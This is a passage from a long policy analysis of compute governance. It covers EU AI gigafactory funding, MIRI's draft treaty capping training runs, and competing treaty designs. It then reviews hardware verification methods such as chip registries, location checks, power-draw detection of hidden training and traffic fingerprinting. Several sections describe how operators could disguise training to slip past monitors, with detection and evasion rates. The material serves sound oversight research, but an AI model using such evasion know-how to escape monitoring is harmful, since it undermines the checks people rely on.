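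Member states have also asked for more time than the original deadline of 12 November 2026 allowed. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports a first extension, to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that countries needed the time to arrange finance and contracts. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a later date for large sites, 30 December.

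Private investors will control most of the new capacity. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, the participating countries must at least match that, and computing time again follows money. If the countries match the EU exactly, the split compares with JUPITER's as follows:

| | EU's time | Countries' time | Private consortium's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
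| JUPITER, 24,000 chips | 50%, or 12,000 chips | 50%, or 12,000 chips | None |
| Large gigafactory, 96,000 chips | 17%, or 16,300 chips | 17%, or 16,300 chips | 66%, or 63,400 chips |

A site four times the size of JUPITER would give the EU only about a third more computing time. The public funders keep some control over the rest, because a body of Commission and national representatives must approve any change of ultimate ownership and any agreement to give foreign entities access that might raise security concerns. The chips will be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so EuroHPC will need the US government's continued permission to buy the hardware on which it allots time.

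### Proposals for a wider pool

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when she announced them in February 2025, but CERN works quite differently. Its member states pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. A true CERN for AI would own its chips and employ its own researchers. Rich countries would pay most of the costs without getting more votes, which they accept more easily for particle physics than they would for a technology with large commercial and military value.

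CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory would find both rules hard to keep, because its best models would be worth stealing and some might be dangerous to release. EuroHPC has already moved away from the rule against military work. Its 2021 rules required the use of its machines to "focus on civilian applications", but the 2026 amendment dropped those words.

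Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, propose an International Compute Governance Consortium that would start by gathering information. Owners of large clusters in member states would report where their chips are, how much computing they can do and who uses them. The consortium would study how unevenly compute is spread and write standards for its use and distribution. The G7 countries would help found it, any country could join, and the members would govern it together. Behrens and colleagues don't say how members would vote or divide the cost. The consortium would have no chips to allocate, but they hope it would prepare the way for a later organisation that controls access to compute.

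A global fund would do more for countries that have no advanced chips. A United Nations advisory body recommended one in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments and companies would contribute voluntarily, in money or in kind, and an independent board would decide how to distribute the contributions. The UN Secretary-General has since suggested a target of up to 3 billion dollars. The full amount would pay for about five machines like JUPITER, to be shared by more than a hundred countries, at the exchange rate used in the Associated Press article *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

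Giving time on existing machines would cost less. EuroHPC's board can already admit users from any country in justified cases, as long as it takes the EU's interests into account. If the board set aside 5 per cent of the EU's hours on JUPITER, about 100 projects a year could have 50,000 chip-hours each. A hospital in Malawi could train a model without waiting for its government to build a data centre and a power supply. But the hospital would depend on a board in which Malawi has no vote, and which could end the arrangement at any time.

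### Objections to pooled compute

All of these pools look too small to steer AI, and a company with its own chips never has to apply for time, so EuroHPC cannot impose conditions on it. EuroHPC still has a good defence as science policy, which is that it aims to help people who would otherwise have no access, and that modest machines are enough for much useful science. It can also attach conditions that a commercial provider would not. For example, the 2026 rules let EuroHPC give free time to projects that build advanced open models, if public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use the results.

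More money might not solve the problem of size. Industry experts cited in Fakti.bg's report say very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that about 30 per cent of demand is for training and 70 per cent for inference, and they object to a requirement to divide capacity equally between the two. The report doesn't name these experts, so it is unclear whether any has a stake in the bidding. But TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a bid, is also wary of the economics.

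Another complaint is that the system favours rich hosts, since a country that can pay half the cost of a machine gets half of its time. The EU's share is meant to correct this by letting a researcher in Cyprus apply for JUPITER on the same terms as one in Munich. Smaller countries can also host together. Telia and Nokia's consortium, for instance, plans linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. But experienced groups do better in scientific review, and most of them work in places that already have money and machines, so equal terms help Cyprus less than they seem to. A world pool that used the same method would have much larger gaps between its members, and would probably have to reserve hours for poorer countries even if some of their projects ranked lower.

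In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that public pools such as the AI Factories still have gatekeepers, because power passes from the investors who choose which companies to fund to the officials who write the allocation rules. He also warns that large public programmes like the gigafactories tend to fall under the influence of favoured national companies. His remedies include requiring open weights from those who use public compute, and linking several pools so that no single operator controls access.

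EuroHPC's published calls and outside reviewers limit this danger, although its board can set different rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU. A start-up that EuroHPC turns down can also rent chips from a cloud company the same day, if it can afford them. If a world body controlled all advanced chips, the start-up would have no such alternative, so a mistaken or biased refusal would do far more harm.

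## A proposed treaty to cap training and pool AI chips

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, would put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under inspection and ban large training runs. It would not give anyone computing time, unlike EuroHPC, which allots time on its own machines but has no control over anyone else's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter conference version under the same title.

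The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which may take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI is known for the view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would destroy humanity, but the case for the treaty rests on the weaker claim that the risk is too high to accept. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept nothing close to that risk from nuclear plants. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most put the chance lower.

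### Limits on training

Nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so the draft sets its limits in compute.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computing developers already use to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using these models, since many have published weights that no treaty can recall. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

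In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would each have to approve the run in writing. A Korean company training a translation model with 10^23 operations would therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing. The treaty's agency could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the threshold for the ban.

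### Why sixteen chips

Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is far stricter than the American rule on remote access, which starts at about 760. The cluster limit and the training ban depend on each other, because the number of chips determines how long a run takes:

*time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)*

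Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent, and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. For 16 chips and a run of 10^24 operations, this gives:

*10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years*

They call these inputs realistic but optimistic. The same run would take about five years at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed. The next table uses their inputs and adds their timetable for finding clusters of each size.

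| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Deadline for registering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

An owner allowed to keep 1,000 undeclared chips could break the training ban in under two weeks. With 16 chips, it would take two years, and by then a more efficient method or a newer chip would probably have overtaken the resulting model. A lower limit would be safer, but small clusters are much harder for authorities to find.

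The cluster limit gives less protection against further training of older models. Sixteen undeclared chips could reach that limit, 10^23, in about ten weeks.

The timetable also leaves time for unregistered training. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the more detailed plan in an appendix gives them until the second year to register the smallest. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete six training runs of 10^24 operations in two years, but it would need 32 years for one run of 10^26. The delay would therefore mostly allow models well below the frontier.

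### Where the chips would go

Consolidation would not change who owns the chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be open to inspectors, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally move into larger monitored buildings. For example, a university with 64 chips in a basement would ship them to such a site and use them over the internet, much like a cloud service.

Members would report each planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Monitoring would begin in the factory. The agency would normally allow sales of chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders. This resembles Euratom's power over supply contracts.

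The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but the draft has no article on how members would divide them. It would set rules for where chips may be located and how they may be used, and leave their distribution among members to the market.

Running existing models would remain legal, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training, using methods whose reliability is still uncertain. The draft assumes that existing models can do little to help create superintelligence, a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025. They accept that a model able to automate AI research would require controls on inference too. Developers have since released much more capable models, so negotiators would need to recheck the assumption.

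### Limits on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and about two after the second, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. One invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven.

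The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would decide which of this research members must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

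That line would be hard to draw. A researcher who halves the data needed to train a model on X-rays may have found a method that works just as well for a chatbot. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but the researcher would first have to realise that she had made one.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Large secret projects would probably be discovered, but according to the commentary, a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might not be.

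The commentary cites a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. No court has settled whether that is constitutional. The commentary also cites past export controls on cryptography, a less encouraging example because the United States failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

### A council of two

The agency, called the Coalition Technical Body, would run inspections, maintain the list of approved methods and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold for 30 days. An Executive Council would sit above the agency, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the agency's decisions. The council could also amend the treaty for everyone, while other treaty members could only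 recommend amendments.

This body would be supranational for most countries but intergovernmental for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board is much larger and has no vetoes. A Security Council with two permanent members and no others would be a closer comparison.

The veto also weakens inspection where it matters most, in China and the United States. A member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus, so either country could block a search on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification with satellites and intelligence services. Whistleblowers would be another source of information, and members would offer them asylum.

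Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips but would have no seat, and its political status makes even membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects nuclear sites there through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

### From a complaint to an air strike

A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

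Any member could also take what the draft calls protective actions against another member or a non-member, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a state would first have to try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards but wouldn't have to authorise it.

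These powers are broader than they look because one of the draft's definitions presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims to create superintelligence. A company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 operations and no permission would fall under that presumption, even though the model might be less capable than ones already in use. The state taking action would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but only to a council on which it might have a veto.

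A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or destroy its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### A start in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once, and they sketch one possible sequence. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The next stage would add secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. The two countries would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full treaty took effect. The last two stages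 would be solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

The US–China incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one part of the second stage. But a channel for discussing accidents does not require either country to give up anything, so it is weak evidence that either would accept the later stages.

### Two designs that allow large training runs

Belfield would regulate the largest training runs instead of banning them. His threshold is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI limit, and he expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few companies. Developers would notify their government before a run, and later might need a risk assessment and approval. An International AI Agency would check these national systems, promote research and share the benefits.

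A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage by barring countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would offer countries something in return for accepting inspection, in this case access to chips. The import ban would matter little, however, to a country that makes its own. Governments would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits. Unlike the MIRI draft, which makes China a founder, Belfield's plan would start with the United States and its allies, who would train frontier models in a joint project, and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

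Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier treaty proposals and found compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some of the proposals would let only an international laboratory train the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exception and propose a conditional treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a threshold and audit any model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models.

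The conditional treaty would restrict development much less than a ban if the tests worked, since safe models could go ahead. But the British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so the treaty's effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove safety, the treaty becomes a ban in practice, because nobody can yet do so for a frontier model. If the institute must prove danger, a model with an undetected dangerous ability goes ahead. Scholefield and colleagues say both that institutes should be convinced the risk is acceptable and that a pause follows when they find it unacceptable, which does not settle what happens when an institute is unsure.

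| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may the body decide? | Which large training runs, chip transfers and research go ahead | Whether a country's regulation qualifies it to import advanced chips | Whether a model above the threshold is too risky |
| Who would give it that power? | Treaty members, with vetoes for the United States and China | Allied states at first, others later | Treaty members, acting through national institutes |
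| How would it know of a breach? | Inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers | A chip registry, audits and checks on national regulators | Model audits, reports from cloud companies and inspections |
| What can it do about one? | Sanctions, removal of chips; members may use force | Stop chip imports | Call for a pause, which the state must enforce |
| Who stays outside? | Non-members, who lose access to new chips | Countries without a certified system | Non-members, though it needs the United States and China to work |

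### When the limits should end

The ban is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping it until there have been several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), experts agree on the methods, and there is strong protection against misuse. But the draft has no expiry date. Lifting the limits would take consensus on the council, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely, even if every other country thought the danger had passed.

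Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly cover how one country may leave. He judges possible conditions for ending an agreement by four standards, from most to least important: whether they track the real risk, how much sovereignty they leave to states, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether they have precedents.

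A fixed end date is clear but isn't tied to risk, and developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing an enormous training run. A council of experts would track the risk better, but governments might disagree with it about which risks count. The experts could instead judge progress on a list of specific technical problems. That progress would be easier to check, but the list might leave out the problem that matters.

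Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Governments could sign before agreeing on what safety requires, but the hardest negotiation would then come after companies had spent years waiting for the limits to end.

Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, whereas the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of the country's chips. Finke is concerned about an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond in roughly that time. Scher and colleagues worry more that one departure would set off a race. A short notice period makes the treaty safer to join, but it also makes leaving easier. The better choice depends on whether members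 can stop outsiders from getting chips.

### What members would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, expose secrets, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They think avoiding extinction justifies all of this.

The treaty would lose fewer of AI's benefits than a total ban, because existing models would keep running and safe specialised systems could still improve. But any cure that depended on a more capable general model would be delayed, perhaps for decades.

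The treaty would expose some countries' secrets more than others'. Inspectors could not take data away, and sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors. But the agency would have to pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company would reveal its methods to officials of its two strongest rivals, while France would have no equal right to information about American and Chinese companies.

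The proposal's response to concerns about authoritarian abuse is that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it, with no way for anyone to remove them. That comparison is persuasive only if such a system is likely soon, whereas the abuses the treaty could enable require no new technology. A government would have lists of researchers, a legal reason to question them, and the right to have an official present when foreign inspectors interviewed them. Narrow powers and outside scrutiny would help, but mostly in countries that already have independent courts.

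### Would governments sign it?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to a halt, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. This may be true, but it assumes that anyone who understands the danger will agree with MIRI about its size. Finke's scenario similarly assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

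Even a leader who accepted the 10 per cent figure might reject the treaty if she expected the other side to cheat, because stopping could then seem more dangerous than continuing. The treaty's elaborate verification is meant to address that fear, so the treaty's political prospects depend partly on whether the verification technology works.

Scholefield and colleagues think the public may respond only to concrete harm. Australia's plans for an AI regulator after the Medicare breach fit that view, but this typical response is far more limited than the proposed treaty.

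### Countries outside, and power inside

The first measure against non-members would be to deny them chips and chipmaking machines. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, unless members decided to stop that too. Denying them hardware would work slowly, because a non-member that already had 1,000 H100s could train a model large enough to be banned in 12 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take it more than three years, by which time many of the chips would be old. Export controls could hold back a country with few chips and no chip industry, but not one that could make its own chips.

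Smuggling is another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. China would be a party to this treaty, but smugglers could supply other buyers. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring nearly every country into the treaty, which is plausible if the two countries really cooperate.

That pressure is also why the treaty could entrench existing power. The United States and China would hold the vetoes, and their companies could go on selling models trained before the ban with far more than 10^24 operations, while a Brazilian company could not train a comparable model. Models with published weights would reduce this disadvantage, since anyone could use them. Scher and colleagues argue that the design reflects who already has power over AI, and that the council could admit more members.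 Compared with the present American controls, countries outside the council would at least have written rules and a complaints procedure, but they would need permission from two governments instead of one.

### The use of force

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that the treaty would license war by saying that states already attack programmes they fear. They cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that writing the practice into a treaty would limit it and make the threat of attack more credible.

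The limits would be better than none. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, and the UN Charter recognises self-defence in response to an armed attack. International lawyers have long disputed whether it also permits a strike to prevent a future danger. The evidence for a strike can also be wrong. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found none of the weapons stockpiles their government had been sure existed. A training run would be even harder to identify from outside than a weapons stockpile.

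None of the targets in those examples had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, so the threat would be least believable against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a possible alternative, in which each country's officials install switches that can permanently shut down the other's clusters. Both governments would have to trust that the switches worked and that nobody else could use them. The commentary suggests that chip security strong enough to resist a capable state is still two to five years away.

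## Checking what AI chips are used for

A treaty that limits AI training needs inspectors who can find the chips and tell what they are computing. Inspectors could already count chips and visit data centres, but they could not prove what a data centre had computed last month. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, is a little more hopeful. It says outsiders can check the amount of compute, its location, and its split between training and inference, now or in the near future.

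The readiness ratings in this table follow Ansari where the taxonomy covers the method, and published tests where it doesn't.

| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | A country's total computing power | Needs engineering, but no new research |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Secret sites | Needs engineering, but no new research |
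| Site visit | Which chips a building holds and how they connect | The site's layout and security | Ready now |
| Power readings | Whether large-scale training is probably under way | Activity levels and, with fast sensors, a model's design | Ready for crude estimates; prototypes for spotting training |
| Traffic recorder | Whether the operator's account of data going in and out is complete | Little, if only fingerprints leave the site | Design only |
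| Replay of declared work | Whether the work ran as declared | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted facility | Prototypes for inference; research for training |
| Limits built into chips | How much a chip has computed | Little about the work, but the key holder gains power over the owner | Research |

### Counting chips and locating them

A registry like the one Belfield proposes would follow each advanced chip from the factory through sale, resale and scrapping. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so the record would start with a handful of companies. Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips they find in buildings, and a sample would do. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had gone missing, a random check of 300 would very probably reveal it:

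*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95*

The number of chips to check hardly depends on how many the country has. But a registry doesn't list chips sold before it began, and these may include up to a million H100s smuggled into China, by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer 4 milliseconds after sending the question, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key from the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years.

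Governments may object more than companies do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal other strategic information. A defence ministry is unlikely to want its data centres on a list that rivals can read.

### Visiting data centres

Inspectors on site can read serial numbers and trace the cables between chips. Training a large model usually needs very fast links, so loosely connected chips are less worrying than tightly connected ones. Staff can also talk to inspectors, and the Board lists protection for whistleblowers among its four routes to verification.

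Inspectors see only what chips are doing during a visit, and an operator with a few hours' notice can stop a run before they arrive. Surprise visits make this harder, but Ansari points out that inspections take too much labour to provide continuous monitoring. For that, inspectors would need to leave instruments on site.

### Telling training from inference by power use

A site's total power consumption is a crude guide to what its chips are used for. Training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is about a hundredth of what the JUPITER supercomputer drew in a ranking test, so a training run of that size would be too small to notice in a large site's electricity bill.

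The pattern of power use is more informative. About once a second, the chips in a large training run compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. Requests to a chatbot service start and stop irregularly, so its power use has no steady rhythm.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, memory use and power, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They used the data to train a program to separate AI training from other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took readings while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. An operator's software can falsify the chip's own readings but not the external sensor's.

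Both programs learned from examples of AI training, so they can miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the opposite approach, which records an H200 chip's supply current only during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings.

| Test | Undisguised work | Disguised training | False alarms |
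| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% caught for the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% caught for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra test | Part of the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training caught | At least 99.9% caught, usually within seconds | One in 8.8 hours |

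Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean over 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would have to treat any alarm as a reason to look closer, not as proof of cheating.

Kimpson's method also depends on the first recording including all the permitted work and nothing else. Inspectors will notice if they left out some of that work, because the monitor will give constant false alarms. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but not all of them.

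A foreign inspector's sensitive sensor could also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's own results barely changed when they kept only one in 256 of their measurements, so a slower sensor might be adequate and reveal less.

A treaty body would be more likely to get one meter on a building's power supply than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that tracks the rhythm of training in the power draw, even as that rhythm drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings from a meter that took at least two readings a second. The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, but a day has 288 five-minute periods,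 so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence over time and aimed for a 0.1 per cent chance of ever accusing an honest site.

They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked well. Its strongest version hid 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. All the power data was simulated because the team had no measurements from a real site. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand, which operators may install to help the electricity grid, could also flatten the rhythm unless inspectors put a meter on the computers' side of it.

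Disguising a training run takes extra compute or time. In a small experiment, the disguise that worked best against the building's meter required 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The extra compute and time would deter most companies, but a government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept them.

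### How much work a power meter can miss

Treaty thresholds usually concern the total number of operations, which is harder to read from a meter. The same three researchers examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). On Nvidia's A100 chip, the energy for one operation of the declared type ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the details of the work. An inspector has to allow for the expensive case, so an operator whose work is cheap has energy to spare. Hidden operations may need as little as 0.51 picojoules each. If declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the most that the meter could miss is:

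*0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16*

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power a chip draws for purposes other than computing. The answer is a multiple of the chip's full capacity for the declared type of work. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, so the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done of the declared type. This is a worst case that may be impossible in practice, but the researchers demonstrated hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

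The worst case would fall to 0.34 if inspectors reran the declared work on their own chips, measured its energy use, and knew the clock speed of the operator's chips. No deployable method can yet determine that clock speed, and without it the figure stays near 1. Power meters are therefore much more useful for detecting training than for adding up compute.

### Recording traffic and replaying work

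A secret training run is of little use to its owner if the finished model can't leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all data passing through it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The inspector would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and, when challenged, produce it for a secure facility to check.

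The inspector would challenge records at random. If 1 record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. If only 1 in a million were false, the same number of challenges would almost always find none.

The operator may not trust the inspector either, so the design includes optical splitters that would let the operator see everything the device sends to the inspector and confirm that it is only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one. The design would also need guards or cameras, since an employee could carry an AI model out on a disk.

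*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a secure data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun challenged work and compare the results. Ideally, it would report only whether the declared work was correct. But it would need the operator's code, and Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may come to guard such information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together.

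Replay is closer to practical use for inference than for training. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because it picks words somewhat randomly. *DiFR* (2025) controls for this randomness by having the operator and the checker share the random numbers, and it reports detecting subtle changes in how a model runs. Its tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

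Checking can add little to computing time. In tests of *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for networks of independently owned computers, verification added 0.78 per cent to the time a modest language model took. When the system sampled 0.2 per cent of the work instead of 1 per cent, the rate of missed cheating rose from under 0.01 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The cheats in those tests were computer owners cutting corners, and a government would be a stronger opponent.

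During training, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would replay the training between one copy and the next. Ansari considers these methods immature, and cryptographic proofs that would avoid replay still need too much computing. Even a perfect replay would prove only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would need other evidence to show that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends two independent layers of checks, one using network traffic and the other physical sensors, so that an operator would have to defeat both. It would be a warning sign if the declared work ran unusually slowly or the chips drew more power than it needed.

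### Limits built into chips

A chip that counted its own operations would solve much of the problem. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and software can interfere with them. One proposal would place 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would need a signed licence to keep working, and a chip without a licence would stop. At about 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against physical attack.

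The owner has physical access to the chip, so how well such a limit holds depends on who the owner is. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack the software. A well-funded criminal group could buy tools to disturb or eavesdrop on the circuits. A government laboratory could take a chip apart, though not thousands of them. Ansari worries more that governments might tamper with the design or the factory and so weaken every chip at once. No chip can withstand every attack, so the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

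Recent chips can already keep data secret even from the computer's owner, so a developer and an evaluator could test a private model on private questions and see only the score. The Board doubts that this protection would withstand every government. The versions Ansari reviewed also worked on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

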